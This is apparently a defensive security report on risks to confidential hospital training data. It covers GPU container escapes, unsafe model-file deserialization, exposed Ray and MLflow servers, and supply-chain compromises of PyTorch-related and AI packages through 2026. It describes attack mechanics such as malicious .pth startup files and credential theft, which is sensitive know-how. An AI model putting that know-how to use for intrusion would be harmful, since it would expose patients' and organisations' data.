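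Wiz had disclosed a similar escape, CVE-2024-0132, the year before. In July 2026 NVIDIA published CVE-2026-24260, a flaw in which the toolkit checks something and acts on it a moment later, so an attacker can change it in between. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) gives a score of 8.5 and lists all toolkit versions up to 1.19.0 as affected. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* says version 1.19.1 contains the fix. NVIDIA's description mentions running code, gaining privileges and tampering with data, but not disclosing information, so a hospital that searched the descriptions for disclosure alone would miss this flaw. The score still includes a high impact on confidentiality, since someone who can run code with high privileges can also read files.

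Wiz recommends separating customers with at least one barrier stronger than a container, such as a virtual machine. The company sells cloud security, so it benefits from this advice, but three container escapes in three years are good evidence for it.

### Traffic between GPUs and servers

By default, neither NCCL nor PyTorch encrypts the traffic between the two servers, and PyTorch's distributed features run code for anyone who can reach that network. vLLM, a program for running trained language models, inherits this weakness because it uses the same features, and its documentation repeats PyTorch's warning.

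An attacker might reach it from another customer's machine if the operator has not separated the two. An accidental memory error in NCCL's message handling could also expose the notes if an attacker already controlled one of the servers.

Researchers have reported several ways to attack PyTorch's distributed features, but vulnerability databases disagree on whether these are flaws. The Debian project, which packages PyTorch for its version of Linux, calls one of them a "non issue" in *CVE-2024-48063* because PyTorch documents the feature for internal communication only, though Debian still lists PyTorch 2.6.0 as vulnerable. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-259* (2024), an entry in a database of open-source vulnerabilities, notes that several parties dispute the same flaw because they consider the behavior intended, yet lists it as fixed in version 2.5.0. Fluid Attacks' *Insecure deserialization In torch*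 records that a similar advisory was withdrawn because it "describes known functionality of PyTorch".

These disagreements affect the results of automated scanners, which compare installed packages with such lists. In *1 High-Security vulnerability found in Black Duck scan*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user had updated from version 2.2.2 to 2.4.1 because a scanner reported a high risk in the distributed features, but the warning remained. Another participant suggested that the warning referred to CVE-2024-5480, which had since been marked as rejected in the CVE list, probably because PyTorch's policy allows these features only in trusted environments. The hospital's scan can therefore pass or fail with the same open connections, depending on the list. The hospital would learn more by asking the operator who else can reach the network.

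### Training frameworks and model files

Many flaws in training frameworks arise when the software loads a file. Python usually stores objects in a format called pickle. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these can call Python functions with inputs from the file. An ordinary checkpoint uses such calls to recreate tables of numbers, but a malicious one can use them to run commands on the machine. The commands run during loading, before anyone has used the model, with all the rights of the training job. For this reason, PyTorch tells users to treat models as programs.

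The hospital's run loads at least one file from outside, the open-weight model, which the developer probably downloads from a public hub such as Hugging Face. An attacker could upload a malicious file there and wait for someone to load it. If the loader runs any code in the file, the attacker needs no other flaw to execute their own code during training.

The run also loads its own checkpoints when it resumes after a crash. If the job saves them to the operator's storage service and does not check them for tampering when it loads them, a malicious storage service could replace a checkpoint with one containing code that would run in the same environment as the decrypted notes. The service would then be back inside the trusted computing base, even though the hospital had encrypted the notes and kept the key.

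#### The bulletins of 2026

AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Megatron LM) Products March 2026 Security Update Advisory* (2026) reports that NVIDIA published security bulletins for seven products on 24 March 2026. The security site BeyondMachines lists five flaws in Megatron-LM, which version 0.15.3 fixes. One, CVE-2026-24150, lets an attacker run code through a malicious checkpoint. Another, CVE-2025-33247, is in the loading of settings for quantization (storing a model's numbers with fewer bits), so a settings file can be as dangerous as a weights file.

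Both flaws have a score of 7.8, but the first one's ratings don't match its description. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24150* (2026) describes an attacker who convinces a user to load a file, while the ratings are for an attacker who already has an account and doesn't need a user to do anything. The score happens to be 7.8 either way, because the values for no account (0.85) and a required user action (0.62) have the same product as those for an account (0.62) and no user action (0.85). The difference matters to the hospital because an attacker without an account could be anyone who publishes models.

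Apex, an NVIDIA library that speeds up training in PyTorch, had the only critical flaw of these three frameworks, CVE-2025-33244. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-33244* (2026) gives it a severity score of 9.0 and lists it as exploitable from a neighbouring network. It affects only installations with PyTorch earlier than version 2.6, probably because version 2.6 made a safer way of loading files the default. GCVE's *CVE-2025-33244* (2026) identifies the fix by a code change, so a developer can't tell from the version number alone whether a copy of Apex includes it. If the hospital's developer used PyTorch 2.10 and an old Megatron-LM, only the two flaws with lower scores would affect the run.

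Three flaws in NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building and fine-tuning models, followed in June. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2026) describes them as open to authenticated attackers. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-24155* (2026) lists one as code injection, in which a program runs data as code, with a severity score of 7.8 and a fix in version 2.7.3. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24228* (2026) classes another as unsafe deserialization. A month later, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described a flaw in the way NeMo reads checkpoints. The organisation, which collects flaws from researchers and passes them to suppliers, had reported this one to NVIDIA 160 days earlier.

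#### Safer formats and restricted loading

According to PyTorch's policy, safetensors is the safest format for sharing weights. A safetensors file contains tables of numbers and a short description of them, but no instructions to run. If the developer downloads the open-weight model in this format, the weights file itself has nowhere to hold malicious code, but a model usually comes with other files, such as its settings and sometimes its own Python code. Safetensors can also store fewer kinds of data than pickle.

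Those other files can carry an attack too. In April 2025 the security company Palo Alto Networks found that NeMo and two other libraries, Salesforce's Uni2TS and Apple's FlexTok, could run code hidden in a model's metadata, the information a library uses to set the model up. Changing only the format of the weights would not have stopped this attack. Models that use the three libraries have been downloaded more than 10 million times from Hugging Face, according to TechRadar's *Python libraries used in top AI and ML tools hacked*. NVIDIA rated the severity of its flaw at 7.8 and Salesforce rated its own at 9.8, although both flaws came from the same misuse of a shared third-party library. The suppliers had fixed all three libraries by the end of July.

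For checkpoints that still use pickle, PyTorch offers a restricted loading option called `weights_only`. It accepts the few object types that a normal checkpoint needs and refuses other instructions. This would stop the simple attack in which a file calls a function to run commands, but the restriction has failed at least twice. OSV's *PyTorch* includes a report from the finder of the first flaw, who points out that developers turned the option on because they knew ordinary loading was unsafe. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) gives that flaw a score of 9.3 on CVSS version 4 and lists PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 as affected.

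The second failure became public in January 2026. GCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) describes how a malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory during restricted loading and might then run code. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) gives the flaw a score of 8.8 and notes that a user has to load the file. PyTorch 2.10.0 fixes it. Version 2.6.0 contained the flaw even though the policy that came with it called restricted loading secure "to our knowledge". Some packages that people install today are also vulnerable, including Debian's PyTorch 1.13.1 and 2.6.0, according to Debian's *CVE-2026-24747*.

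The developer could convert the downloaded model to safetensors on a separate machine that holds no patient data. Malicious code in the original file would then run where it could not read any notes. This does not help with the run's own checkpoints, which contain more than weights. For those, the job could store a cryptographic fingerprint of each file where the storage service cannot change it, and load a file only if it matches its fingerprint.

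### Schedulers and tracking tools

Ray's job interface is designed to run the code that people send to it. Ray's *Security* states that "Ray faithfully executes code that is passed to it". Anyone who can reach the interface can therefore run code on the cluster, unless something else stops them. *Security* also warns that Ray does not isolate the jobs in one cluster from each other or control what individual developers may do there. If the hospital's developer also used its Ray cluster for other clients, code from another client's job could reach the notes.

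A researcher reported the open interface as a flaw, which is now tracked as CVE-2023-48022. Anyscale, the company behind Ray, disputes the report on the grounds that Ray is not meant for use outside a strictly controlled network, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023). Since version 2.52.0, Ray can require a secret token from anyone who submits a job. The check is off by default in that version, and Anyscale plans to turn it on by default later, according to GCVE's *GHSA-gx77-xgc2-4888* (2025). Ray's developers also warn that the token is readable when sent over unencrypted connections.

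Many users did not follow the advice about networks. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* described a first series of attacks in 2024, which the company named ShadowRay. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) reported a second series by different attackers. By then more than 230,000 Ray servers were reachable from the internet, some of them decoys set up by researchers. The number that attackers had broken into is unknown. Oligo sells protection against such attacks, but its report includes detailed evidence from the clusters.

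The attackers mainly wanted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. They also stole the password to a company's production database. One server they broke into had access to a 240 GB archive of another organisation's source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz show that the attackers could have copied the archive, but not that they did. The hospital's notes are 2 GB, less than a hundredth of that size, and would be far quicker to copy.

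A separate flaw in Ray weakens the advice to rely on a private network. SC Media's *Critical vulnerability in Ray framework allows remote code execution* explains that CVE-2025-62593 lets a malicious web page or advertisement send commands to Ray through a developer's browser. The browser is already inside the private network, so a firewall that blocks outside connections does not stop the attack. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) confirmed on 17 August 2026 that attackers were using the flaw and gave federal agencies three days to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Ray 2.52.0 fixes the flaw.

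Tools that never handle the notes can also expose them. MLflow, which tracks training runs and their results, had a critical flaw that let outsiders make its server send requests to internal addresses. *MLflow Vulnerability Exploited for Cloud Credential Theft* (Arghire, 2026) reports that attackers used the flaw in August 2026 to steal cloud credentials. With the right credentials, an attacker could download the hospital's notes without accessing the training job, unless the hospital had encrypted the notes with its own key.

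### Which flaws attackers have used

CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* lists flaws that attackers are known to have used. CISA also adds a short assessment to many CVE records, including whether it knows of any exploitation at that time. The table combines these assessments with reports from security companies.

| Flaw | What an attacker needs first | Evidence of attacks |
|---|---|---|
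| Ray's open job interface, CVE-2023-48022 | A network path to Ray | Attacks from late 2023, still under way in November 2025 |
| Ray through the browser, CVE-2025-62593 | A developer who opens a malicious page | Attacks confirmed in August 2026 |
| MLflow, CVE-2026-64849 | A network path to the MLflow server | Attacks reported in August 2026 |
| GPU driver, CVE-2026-24187 | An account or job on the server | None known on 26 May 2026 |
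| Container Toolkit, CVE-2025-23266 | A prepared image that starts on the server | None known on 18 July 2025 |
| Container Toolkit, CVE-2026-24260 | Ordinary privileges and good timing | None known on 13 November 2026 |
| Megatron-LM, CVE-2026-24150 | A malicious checkpoint that someone loads | None known on 25 March 2026 |
| NeMo metadata, CVE-2025-23304 | A malicious model that someone loads | None known in December 2025 |
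| PyTorch restricted loading, CVE-2026-24747 | A malicious checkpoint that someone loads | None known on 30 January 2026 |

CISA often assesses flaws within days of publication, so an early "none" is weak evidence about what happened afterwards. It assessed the GPU driver flaw on the day the CVE record appeared and, according to GCVE, the 2025 container escape three days after NVIDIA's bulletin. Ray's browser flaw had been public for about nine months when CISA confirmed attacks on it. The evidence on the 2026 container flaw is better, because OffSeq's *CVE-2026-24260* found no reports more than four months after publication, though OffSeq warns that "a missing step is not evidence of safety".

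Some attacks are also easier to notice than others. Cryptocurrency miners keep processors busy for weeks, and attackers who scan the internet for Ray servers leave traces on many networks. Someone who used a driver flaw to copy 2 GB of notes from a neighbouring job would need to do it only once. The hospital should protect its network interfaces first, since attackers are known to look for them. But it shouldn't assume the driver and container flaws are harmless just because nobody has caught an attacker using them.

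### Close scrutiny or poor code

A long list of published flaws may reflect how hard people have looked rather than how bad the code is. NVIDIA's software attracts many researchers. Pwn2Own offers prizes for breaking it, and NVIDIA runs a disclosure programme and credits outside finders. The reports on huntr's *nvidia / nvidia-container-toolkit* include at least two claimed container escapes from 2026 that huntr marks as duplicates. One, from 22 May, concerns a race between a check and a later action, the same kind of flaw that NVIDIA published on 1 July as CVE-2026-24260.

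Overlap between researchers' findings is mildly encouraging, as it is when two AI agents review the same code, unless the researchers all use the same tools and find the same easy flaws. People also find and fix many flaws in software that is improving.

The same kinds of mistake keep coming back partly because of the software's design, not only because of scrutiny. AhnLab's *NVIDIA Family Security Update Advisory* lists unsafe deserialization and code injection in NeMo among the flaws that NVIDIA fixed in 2025, and both kinds appeared again in June 2026. The Container Toolkit had serious container-escape flaws in 2024 and 2025 and another severe flaw in 2026. Frameworks accept files that can contain instructions, and the toolkit does privileged work for containers that may be malicious, so fixing one flaw leaves room for others.

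Counts of published flaws are therefore a poor way for the hospital to compare products. If its developer is choosing between NeMo and a little-known framework with no CVE numbers, the lesser-known one may have better code, or it may simply never have been examined. Before preferring it, the hospital could ask how it loads model files and whether anyone outside the project has ever tested it for security flaws.

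## How attackers have put malicious code into machine-learning packages

In a supply-chain attack, developers install the attacker's code along with the rest of their training software. The attacker therefore does not have to reach the software first, as they would to exploit an accidental flaw. Between December 2022 and November 2026, attackers put malicious code into two packages used for training, torchtriton and PyTorch Lightning, and into several others that often share machines or build systems with training software. The attacks on LiteLLM and PyTorch Lightning did not require changing the packages' main public source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed them.

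### From source code to an installed package

Most open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Maintainers usually publish a new version through a build system, a server that tests the code, packs it into an archive and uploads it to PyPI. The upload needs a credential, often a token, which is a long password for programs. A developer who wants to use the package then runs an installer, usually pip, which looks up the package by name, downloads the archive and does the same for every dependency.

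Attackers can insert malicious code at several points. The volunteer with the faster file reader changed the source code. Others break into the build system, or steal a publishing credential and upload their own archive. An attacker can also leave the real project alone and register another package under a name that causes the installer to fetch it instead. Malicious checkpoints arrive separately, when the developer downloads a model.

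Most malware on PyPI comes in newly created packages, often with names that resemble a popular package's, according to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026). Careful typing protects a developer against these lookalikes, but not against malware in the real package, which attackers managed to insert in 2026.

| Package | Use | Training software? | What failed | Date of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton | Compiles GPU programs for PyTorch | Yes | Installer chose a false package with the same name | December 2022 |
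| Trivy | Scans software for known flaws | No, runs in build systems | Stolen access token | March 2026 |
| LiteLLM | Sends requests to language models | No, but can share machines with it | Publishing credentials stolen through Trivy | March 2026 |
| PyTorch Lightning | Organises training runs | Yes | Publishing credentials, stolen in an unknown way | April 2026 |
| Agent Framework | Builds AI agents | No, but can share machines with it | Probably a hijacked publishing account | November 2026 |

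### Why an unused package can still run

Some Python packages are distributed as source code, and building them during installation can run a script from the package. Packages on NPM, the JavaScript registry, can specify a command that runs during installation. Attackers used this feature in a malicious version of intercom-client, a package from the customer-service company Intercom, according to GitLab's *GHSA-54pg-9963-v8vg* (2026).

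When a Python program imports a package, Python runs the package's first file from top to bottom. This file normally only prepares functions for later use, but it can contain any instructions, including ones that import other packages. A training script that imports one framework may therefore run code from dozens of packages that the script's author has never heard of.

Python can also run a package's code without any import. Each time Python starts, it reads the .pth files in the folder that holds the installed packages. These files normally list more places for Python to look for packages, but they can also run code. Any Python program that uses the same folder will trigger a malicious .pth file, even if the program never uses the package that installed it. IT-Administrator's *Microsoft-Paket auf PyPI stiehlt Zugangsdaten* describes a malicious .pth file of only 23 bytes.

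PyTorch jobs usually run one Python process for each GPU. A malicious startup file on the hospital's two rented servers would therefore run at least 16 times when training began, each time with the job's permission to read the notes.

### A false package with the right name

In December 2022, PyTorch's nightly builds, test versions made from each day's code, depended on a package called torchtriton. PyTorch published this package on its own download site but had not registered the name on PyPI. Someone else registered the name there and uploaded a copy of the package with malicious code added.

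Developers who installed a nightly build set pip to use PyTorch's index, but pip also searched PyPI. When pip found torchtriton in both places, it installed the PyPI package because, PyTorch later explained, PyPI takes precedence by default. Henrik Plate of the security company Endor Labs, quoted by Infosecurity Magazine, compared the attack to dependency confusion, in which an attacker exploits the rules an installer uses to choose between sources.

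The attack affected people who installed a nightly build of PyTorch on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December. Stable versions did not depend on the package. PyTorch learned of the attack at about 16:40 GMT on 30 December. Infosecurity Magazine reports that over 2,300 developers had downloaded the package in the week before 1 January, though download counts usually include downloads by automated systems.

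The malicious program ran when someone's code imported Triton, which PyTorch does not do by default. It collected the machine's name, the username and the environment variables, which are settings that programs receive when they start and often include passwords. It also read the user's SSH keys, which give access to other machines, and the first 1,000 files in the home folder, skipping any file of 99,999 bytes or more. It sent everything out in encrypted DNS queries. DNS finds the network address for a domain name, so a firewall that blocks web traffic may still let these queries through.

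This is the only one of the five attacks whose known list of files to steal could have included the notes themselves. If the hospital's developer had used a nightly build and kept each note as a separate 2 kB file in the home folder, the program could have taken 1,000 of the million notes. If all the notes were in one 2 GB file, it would have skipped them. The developer would probably have chosen the layout for speed, without considering theft. With either layout, the attacker might have been able to use the stolen SSH keys to return for the remaining notes.

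The creator of the false package denied any malicious intent and said they had deleted the data (Wiz, 2022). The hospital could not verify the deletion and would still have to treat the notes as disclosed.

PyTorch renamed the dependency to pytorch-triton and registered a dummy package on PyPI to prevent a repeat, but this protects only one name. If the hospital's developer keeps private packages on its own index, an outsider who learns the name of one could try the same attack.

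### Credentials stolen from one project after another

#### Trivy

Trivy is an open-source scanner that checks software for known flaws, and many projects run it in their build systems. Aqua Security, which maintains Trivy, made a mistake in one of the scanner's automated tasks on GitHub. In late February 2026, an attacker used the mistake to steal a privileged access token, according to a timeline by the blogger Robert. The security company ARMO reports that the same campaign targeted seven code repositories, including some belonging to Microsoft and Datadog, and broke into five.

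Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March. It removed the faulty task, published a clean version and began to replace its credentials. The replacement took a few days, and the old credentials did not all stop working at the same time. According to OSV's advisory, *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised*, an attacker with an old credential that still worked could have used it to read the new ones as Aqua issued them.

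Published accounts differ on how the attacker still had access. The internet company Akamai reports that the attacker used the token stolen three weeks earlier, whereas ARMO and the advisory suggest that the attacker may have captured replacement credentials. Aqua Security (2026) itself describes "incomplete early containment" followed by "subsequent reuse of access".

On 19 March the attacker published a malicious Trivy release, version 0.69.4. The attacker also changed 76 of the 77 version labels of trivy-action, the component that runs Trivy in GitHub's build system, so that they pointed to code that steals credentials. Projects that requested an older version by its label therefore received the malicious code instead. Robert writes that the Trivy team removed the malicious files the same evening, but by then the code had run in other projects' build systems.

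#### LiteLLM

LiteLLM gives programs a single way to send requests to many companies' language models. Its founders, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), explain in *Security Townhall Updates* how the scanner Trivy led to the theft of their credentials. Their build system did not require a specific version of Trivy, so it picked up the malicious one. All steps of the build shared one environment, which permanently stored the passwords for publishing LiteLLM, so Trivy could read them even though it had no part in publishing.

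The attacker uploaded LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. The day before, the same campaign had reached tools from the security company Checkmarx. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* attributes the attacks to TeamPCP, a criminal group.

The malware in LiteLLM version 1.82.7 was in one file and ran when a program imported that file, according to ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise*. Version 1.82.8 added a startup file, so any use of Python set off the malware. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) describes how attackers used startup files again in October.

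FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) gives the fullest list of what the March malware took. The malware gathered SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, environment variables, command history and cryptocurrency wallets, then encrypted them and sent them to a web address that looked like one of LiteLLM's. If it found suitable credentials for a Kubernetes cluster, it also read all the cluster's stored secrets and tried to start a privileged container on every server. Each container would install a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an attacker return. The backdoor would remain even after LiteLLM was removed.

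FutureSearch, a research company, found the attack because of a bug in the malware. The startup file launched a second Python process to steal data, but that process also read the startup file and launched another. The number of processes grew until the machine crashed. LiteLLM was on that machine only because a code-editor plug-in had installed it as a transitive dependency.

Version 1.82.7 lacked this bug because it had no startup file. Although it had been available for 13 minutes longer than 1.82.8, FutureSearch described 1.82.8 first and added 1.82.7 to its warning only at 12:30 UTC. Without the crash, the attack might well have lasted longer.

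LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more credible because PyPI imposed the quarantine itself. PyPI also received its first report 79 minutes after the upload, when the packages would already have been gone by LiteLLM's account.

During that time, people and automated systems downloaded the two versions more than 119,000 times. PyPI estimates that LiteLLM normally has about 1,700 installations a minute, or roughly 258,000 in 152 minutes. The malicious downloads equal 46 percent of that number. PyPI concludes that 40 to 50 percent of installations took whatever version was latest. The rest had presumably requested an older one.

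*Forty Minutes, Five Months, 2,500 Companies* (paddo, 2026) reports that five months later the security company CloudSEK traced the damage to more than 2,500 organisations and about 434,000 build pipelines. CloudSEK worked from stolen material that the attackers had left in public. On 27 March the attackers also appear to have used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for telephone services.

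#### What LiteLLM could have exposed at the hospital

LiteLLM does not train models, and the hospital would not need it to process the notes. But the security company Integrity360 lists MLflow, a tool for tracking training runs, among the software that relies on it. A developer might also install LiteLLM to have another company's model grade the draft discharge letters. If LiteLLM had been installed in the folder from which the training script loads its packages, the malicious code in version 1.82.8 would have run in every training process.

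The malware was looking for credentials, but stealing them could have exposed every note. If the job kept the storage service password and the hospital's key for decrypting the file in its environment variables, an attacker with both could have downloaded and read the whole collection from anywhere.

On a Kubernetes cluster, the malware could have exposed the notes even if the training job didn't install LiteLLM, because another team's job might have. If that job's credentials allowed the malware to start its privileged containers, the attacker would have controlled the servers and could have read the notes from memory during training.

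### A hijacked training framework

PyTorch Lightning is a separate project from PyTorch, made by the company Lightning AI. It supplies the repetitive parts of a training script, such as the loop that feeds in data and saves checkpoints. MITRE's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026) describes it as a framework to pretrain and fine-tune models, which is what the hospital's developer is doing.

On 30 April 2026 someone published malicious versions 2.6.2 and 2.6.3 of PyTorch Lightning's main package, lightning. The second appeared 13 minutes after the first, according to Sonatype's *PyTorch Lightning Compromised With Two Malicious Package Versions Published*. The technology writer Reinhardt reports that both were available for 42 minutes before the security company Socket's automated scanner flagged them and PyPI removed them. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook gives the detection time as 18 minutes, which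 would be consistent with Reinhardt's figure if PyPI took the remaining time to remove them.

#### How the malware worked

The most detailed analysis, Costa's *Anatomy of the Lightning PyPI compromise* for the security company Safety, identifies 19 lines added near the top of the package's first file. When a program imported Lightning, these lines started a hidden background task that downloaded a JavaScript runtime and used it to run an 11 MB script. The script collected credentials for GitHub, NPM and the large cloud services while Lightning kept working.

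The attacker built the malicious version from the project's current development code, which included three months of ordinary development, so 28 files differed from the last clean version for legitimate reasons. The malicious part involved four files. A reviewer who read only the changes could still have caught it, because an 11 MB block of scrambled JavaScript is unusual in a Python training framework, but most developers install new versions without checking what changed.

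Between the two versions, the attacker removed messages that the malware had printed on the screen. Costa takes this as a sign that a person was improving the attack by hand. Sonatype thinks the changes were meant to avoid detection, and both could be right.

Semgrep's *Shai-Hulud Themed Malware Found in the PyTorch Lightning AI Training Library* (2026) warns that installing the package is enough to activate the malware, but it also says the malware runs when the package is imported. Costa's analysis supports the second description. The difference would affect what the hospital had to investigate, because if its developer had installed version 2.6.3 but heard the news before any program imported it, the malware would not yet have run.

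#### How the attacker was able to publish

Lightning AI has not published a final explanation. In its advisory, last updated on 12 May, the company describes the root cause as still under investigation. The same sentence appears in GitLab's *CVE-2026-44484* (2026), updated on 8 June, and in OSV's *Compromise of PyTorch Lightning PyPi Package Versions* (2026), published on 29 June. Sonatype attributes the attack to a compromised publisher account but gives no evidence that rules out other ways of obtaining publishing rights.

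Costa's evidence comes from traces the uploads left. Lightning's build system normally publishes three related packages within five seconds of each other, but on 30 April only one got new versions, and GitHub had no matching release. The uploads came from a computer with Python 3.14.3, whereas the January release came from one with Python 3.9.25. The attacker therefore most likely bypassed the build system and uploaded the new versions from another machine using valid credentials.

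Those credentials could have come from a leaked token, a hijacked account or a break-in to a maintainer's computer, and Costa does not claim to know which. Lightning AI has since replaced all the credentials for its release process, which would stop an attacker who had only copied a token. But an attacker who still had access to a maintainer's computer, as Trivy's attacker still had access to Aqua's systems, might be able to steal the new credentials too.

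The attacker may also have controlled pl-ghost, a GitHub account belonging to the project. When a security researcher posted a warning on the project's GitHub page, pl-ghost closed it within about a minute and replied with a joke picture. A developer who checked the page could have concluded that nothing was wrong. In the earlier LiteLLM attack, the owner's account also closed the public report, and hundreds of automated accounts flooded the discussion.

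The malicious package is called lightning, but OSV's vulnerability entry lists pytorch-lightning, a related package that, according to Costa, never had a version 2.6.2 or 2.6.3. A scanner that relied on this entry alone could have missed the malicious package.

#### What Lightning could have exposed at the hospital

Here the malicious code would have run in the same process as the data loader, so it could have read the decrypted notes directly. The analyses report a search for credentials and do not mention one for datasets. But Sonatype found that the code also tried to download and run another program from the attacker's server. That program could have done anything the training job could do, including reading the notes.

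The hospital's developer would have had to install the package within the 42 minutes. Someone who installed the latest version once that day, at a random time, had about a 3 percent chance of doing so. But if the developer had built and saved a container image in that period, every later run from the image would have started the malware again, even after PyPI had removed the package.

Developers could receive the malicious Lightning as a dependency of another package. VPN Central's *PyTorch Lightning and Intercom packages hit by credential-stealing supply chain attack*, citing Socket, reports that Intercom traced its breach to an employee's installation of pyannote-audio, a speech-analysis package that brought in the malicious Lightning. The attackers used credentials from a compromised developer account to publish the malicious intercom-client the same day. The hospital's developer could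 have been compromised in the same way, and the company's software would then have put every other client at risk.

### Microsoft's Agent Framework

On 17 November 2026 someone published malicious versions 1.26.1 and 1.26.2 of agent-framework, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building AI agents. The second version appeared after PyPI had quarantined the first, which indicates that the attacker could still publish. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that PyPI blocked the first after 31 minutes and the second after about 8, and estimates 150 downloads. That estimate is plausible because the package is downloaded around 192,500 times a month, or between four and five times a minute.

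Researchers suspect the attacker had gained access to an account with publishing rights, as Infobae's *Una herramienta de Microsoft escondía malware capaz de robar claves de GitHub* (2026) reports. Microsoft closed the project's source repository while it investigated. At the end of November, the company could not say when the repository would reopen, according to ETN's *Microsoftin Python-paketista tehtiin Troijan hevonen*.

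The malware used a startup file, and the toolkit continued to work normally. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that the malware read the environment variables of up to 300 other running programs. This would matter to the hospital even though the toolkit has no role in training. Keeping agent-framework in a separate folder of packages would not have protected the training job's passwords if both ran on the same machine under the same account.

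The malware also requested new access tokens from the cloud service. Cloud operators often let a server prove its identity automatically, so that programs on it can reach storage without a stored password. Any program on the server can usually request these tokens. The security company StepSecurity found no confirmation that the malware's requests succeeded. If they had succeeded on one of the hospital's rented servers, the attacker could have downloaded whatever that server had permission to read. The notes would then have stayed confidential only if the hospital had encrypted them itself and the malware had not also found the key.

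## What the record of attacks says about the risk to training data

Hijackings of widely used packages increased sharply in 2026, and at least one supply-chain attack led to the bulk theft of personal data from a cloud account. But there is no publicly documented case of an attacker using a malicious package to steal confidential records from a training run, so the hospital has to judge that risk without a direct precedent.

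The argument for distrusting the training stack combines four claims: attacks are becoming more common, they reach training software, what they steal exposes training data, and the data owner finds out too late. If all four are true, a package's clean history gives the hospital little reason to trust its next version. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

### Whether attacks are increasing

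Companies' counts of malicious packages differ widely. For 2025, Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) gives 454,648 new ones, while the security company ReversingLabs found just over 10,000, according to Security Boulevard's *Open Source Malware Instances Increased 73% in 2025* (2026).

Sonatype's total is so high mainly because it includes spam. One campaign, IndonesianFoods, flooded NPM with 169,538 packages in November 2025. Sonatype classed 55.9 percent of the year's packages as abuse of the registry, such as collecting reward tokens or promoting links, and 27.5 percent as merely unwanted, such as empty packages. Only 3.9 percent, or about 17,700, stole passwords and other secrets. Sonatype also counts advisories, each of which covers one package or a group of related ones, so a flood of copies inflates this count less. Its *Attacking the Assembly Line* reports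 3,430 advisories in 2025, up from an earlier average of 931 a year.

The trend on PyPI, where developers get most Python training packages, is less clear. ReversingLabs (2026) found 43 percent less malware there in 2025 than in 2024 and links the fall to stricter security, such as mandatory two-factor login. An earlier ReversingLabs report, which ISACA summarises, had already found a drop of more than 85 percent. But Sonatype's figures suggest a rise in 2026. In the first quarter it found 21,764 malicious packages, 18 percent of them on PyPI, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Sonatype IDs 21,764 Open Source Malware Packages in Q1* (2026). That is about 3,900 on PyPI in three months. In all of 2025, Sonatype found fewer than 4,550 on all registries other than NPM, which had more than 99 percent of the malware it found that year.

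Most of these packages are lookalikes or other fakes that hardly anyone installs. Takeovers of established packages matter more because the developer may already depend on them.

The best count of takeovers covers NPM. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *A Difference Without a Distinction*, searched GitHub's malware advisories from April 2023 to September 2026 for packages that had at least three apparently clean versions before the attack. The search found 1,654 packages, about 470 a year, but they came from only 33 incidents. Some incidents were worms, which steal publishing credentials and use them to infect more packages. PyPI seems to have no comparable count.

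Three other sources suggest that takeovers became more frequent in 2026. Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* lists 14 attack campaigns in 2025 and 37 in the first half of 2026. OpenSourceMalware's *The Software Supply Chain Malware Landscape* (2026) reports that account takeovers made up less than 10 percent of each week's malicious packages for most of the first quarter, then surged in May. *Software Supply Chain Threat Landscape 2026* (Malik, 2026) reports that new incidents of all kinds rose from 13 in January to 53 in May, then fell to 37 in July. Phoenix Security and Malik's employer, Rubrik, sell security products, and growing publicity may have led people to report more attacks. Still, the increase is large and appears in all three sources.

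| Who counted | What they counted | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonatype | New malicious or unwanted packages | 2025 | 454,648 |
| Sonatype | Advisories on malicious packages | 2025 | 3,430 |
| ReversingLabs | Malicious packages | 2025 | Over 10,000 |
| Santos-Grueiro | Hijacked established packages on NPM | April 2023 to September 2026 | 1,654 |
| Phoenix Security | Attack campaigns | 2025 | 14 |
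| Phoenix Security | Attack campaigns | January to June 2026 | 37 |

### Whether attacks reach training software

Attacks have rarely reached training software. For language models, the clear cases are torchtriton in 2022 and PyTorch Lightning in 2026. *CHASE* (2026) describes a December 2024 attack that put a cryptocurrency miner into ultralytics, the package for the YOLO object detector. Of the 311 incidents in 2026 that Malik could assign to a registry, 156 involved NPM and about 22 involved PyPI.

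Counting only training packages understates the risk, as the attack on LiteLLM showed. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, reports that one worm infected more than 160 packages on NPM and PyPI in 2026. Attackers also put a credential stealer into the mistralai package on PyPI.

### How a stolen key opens the data

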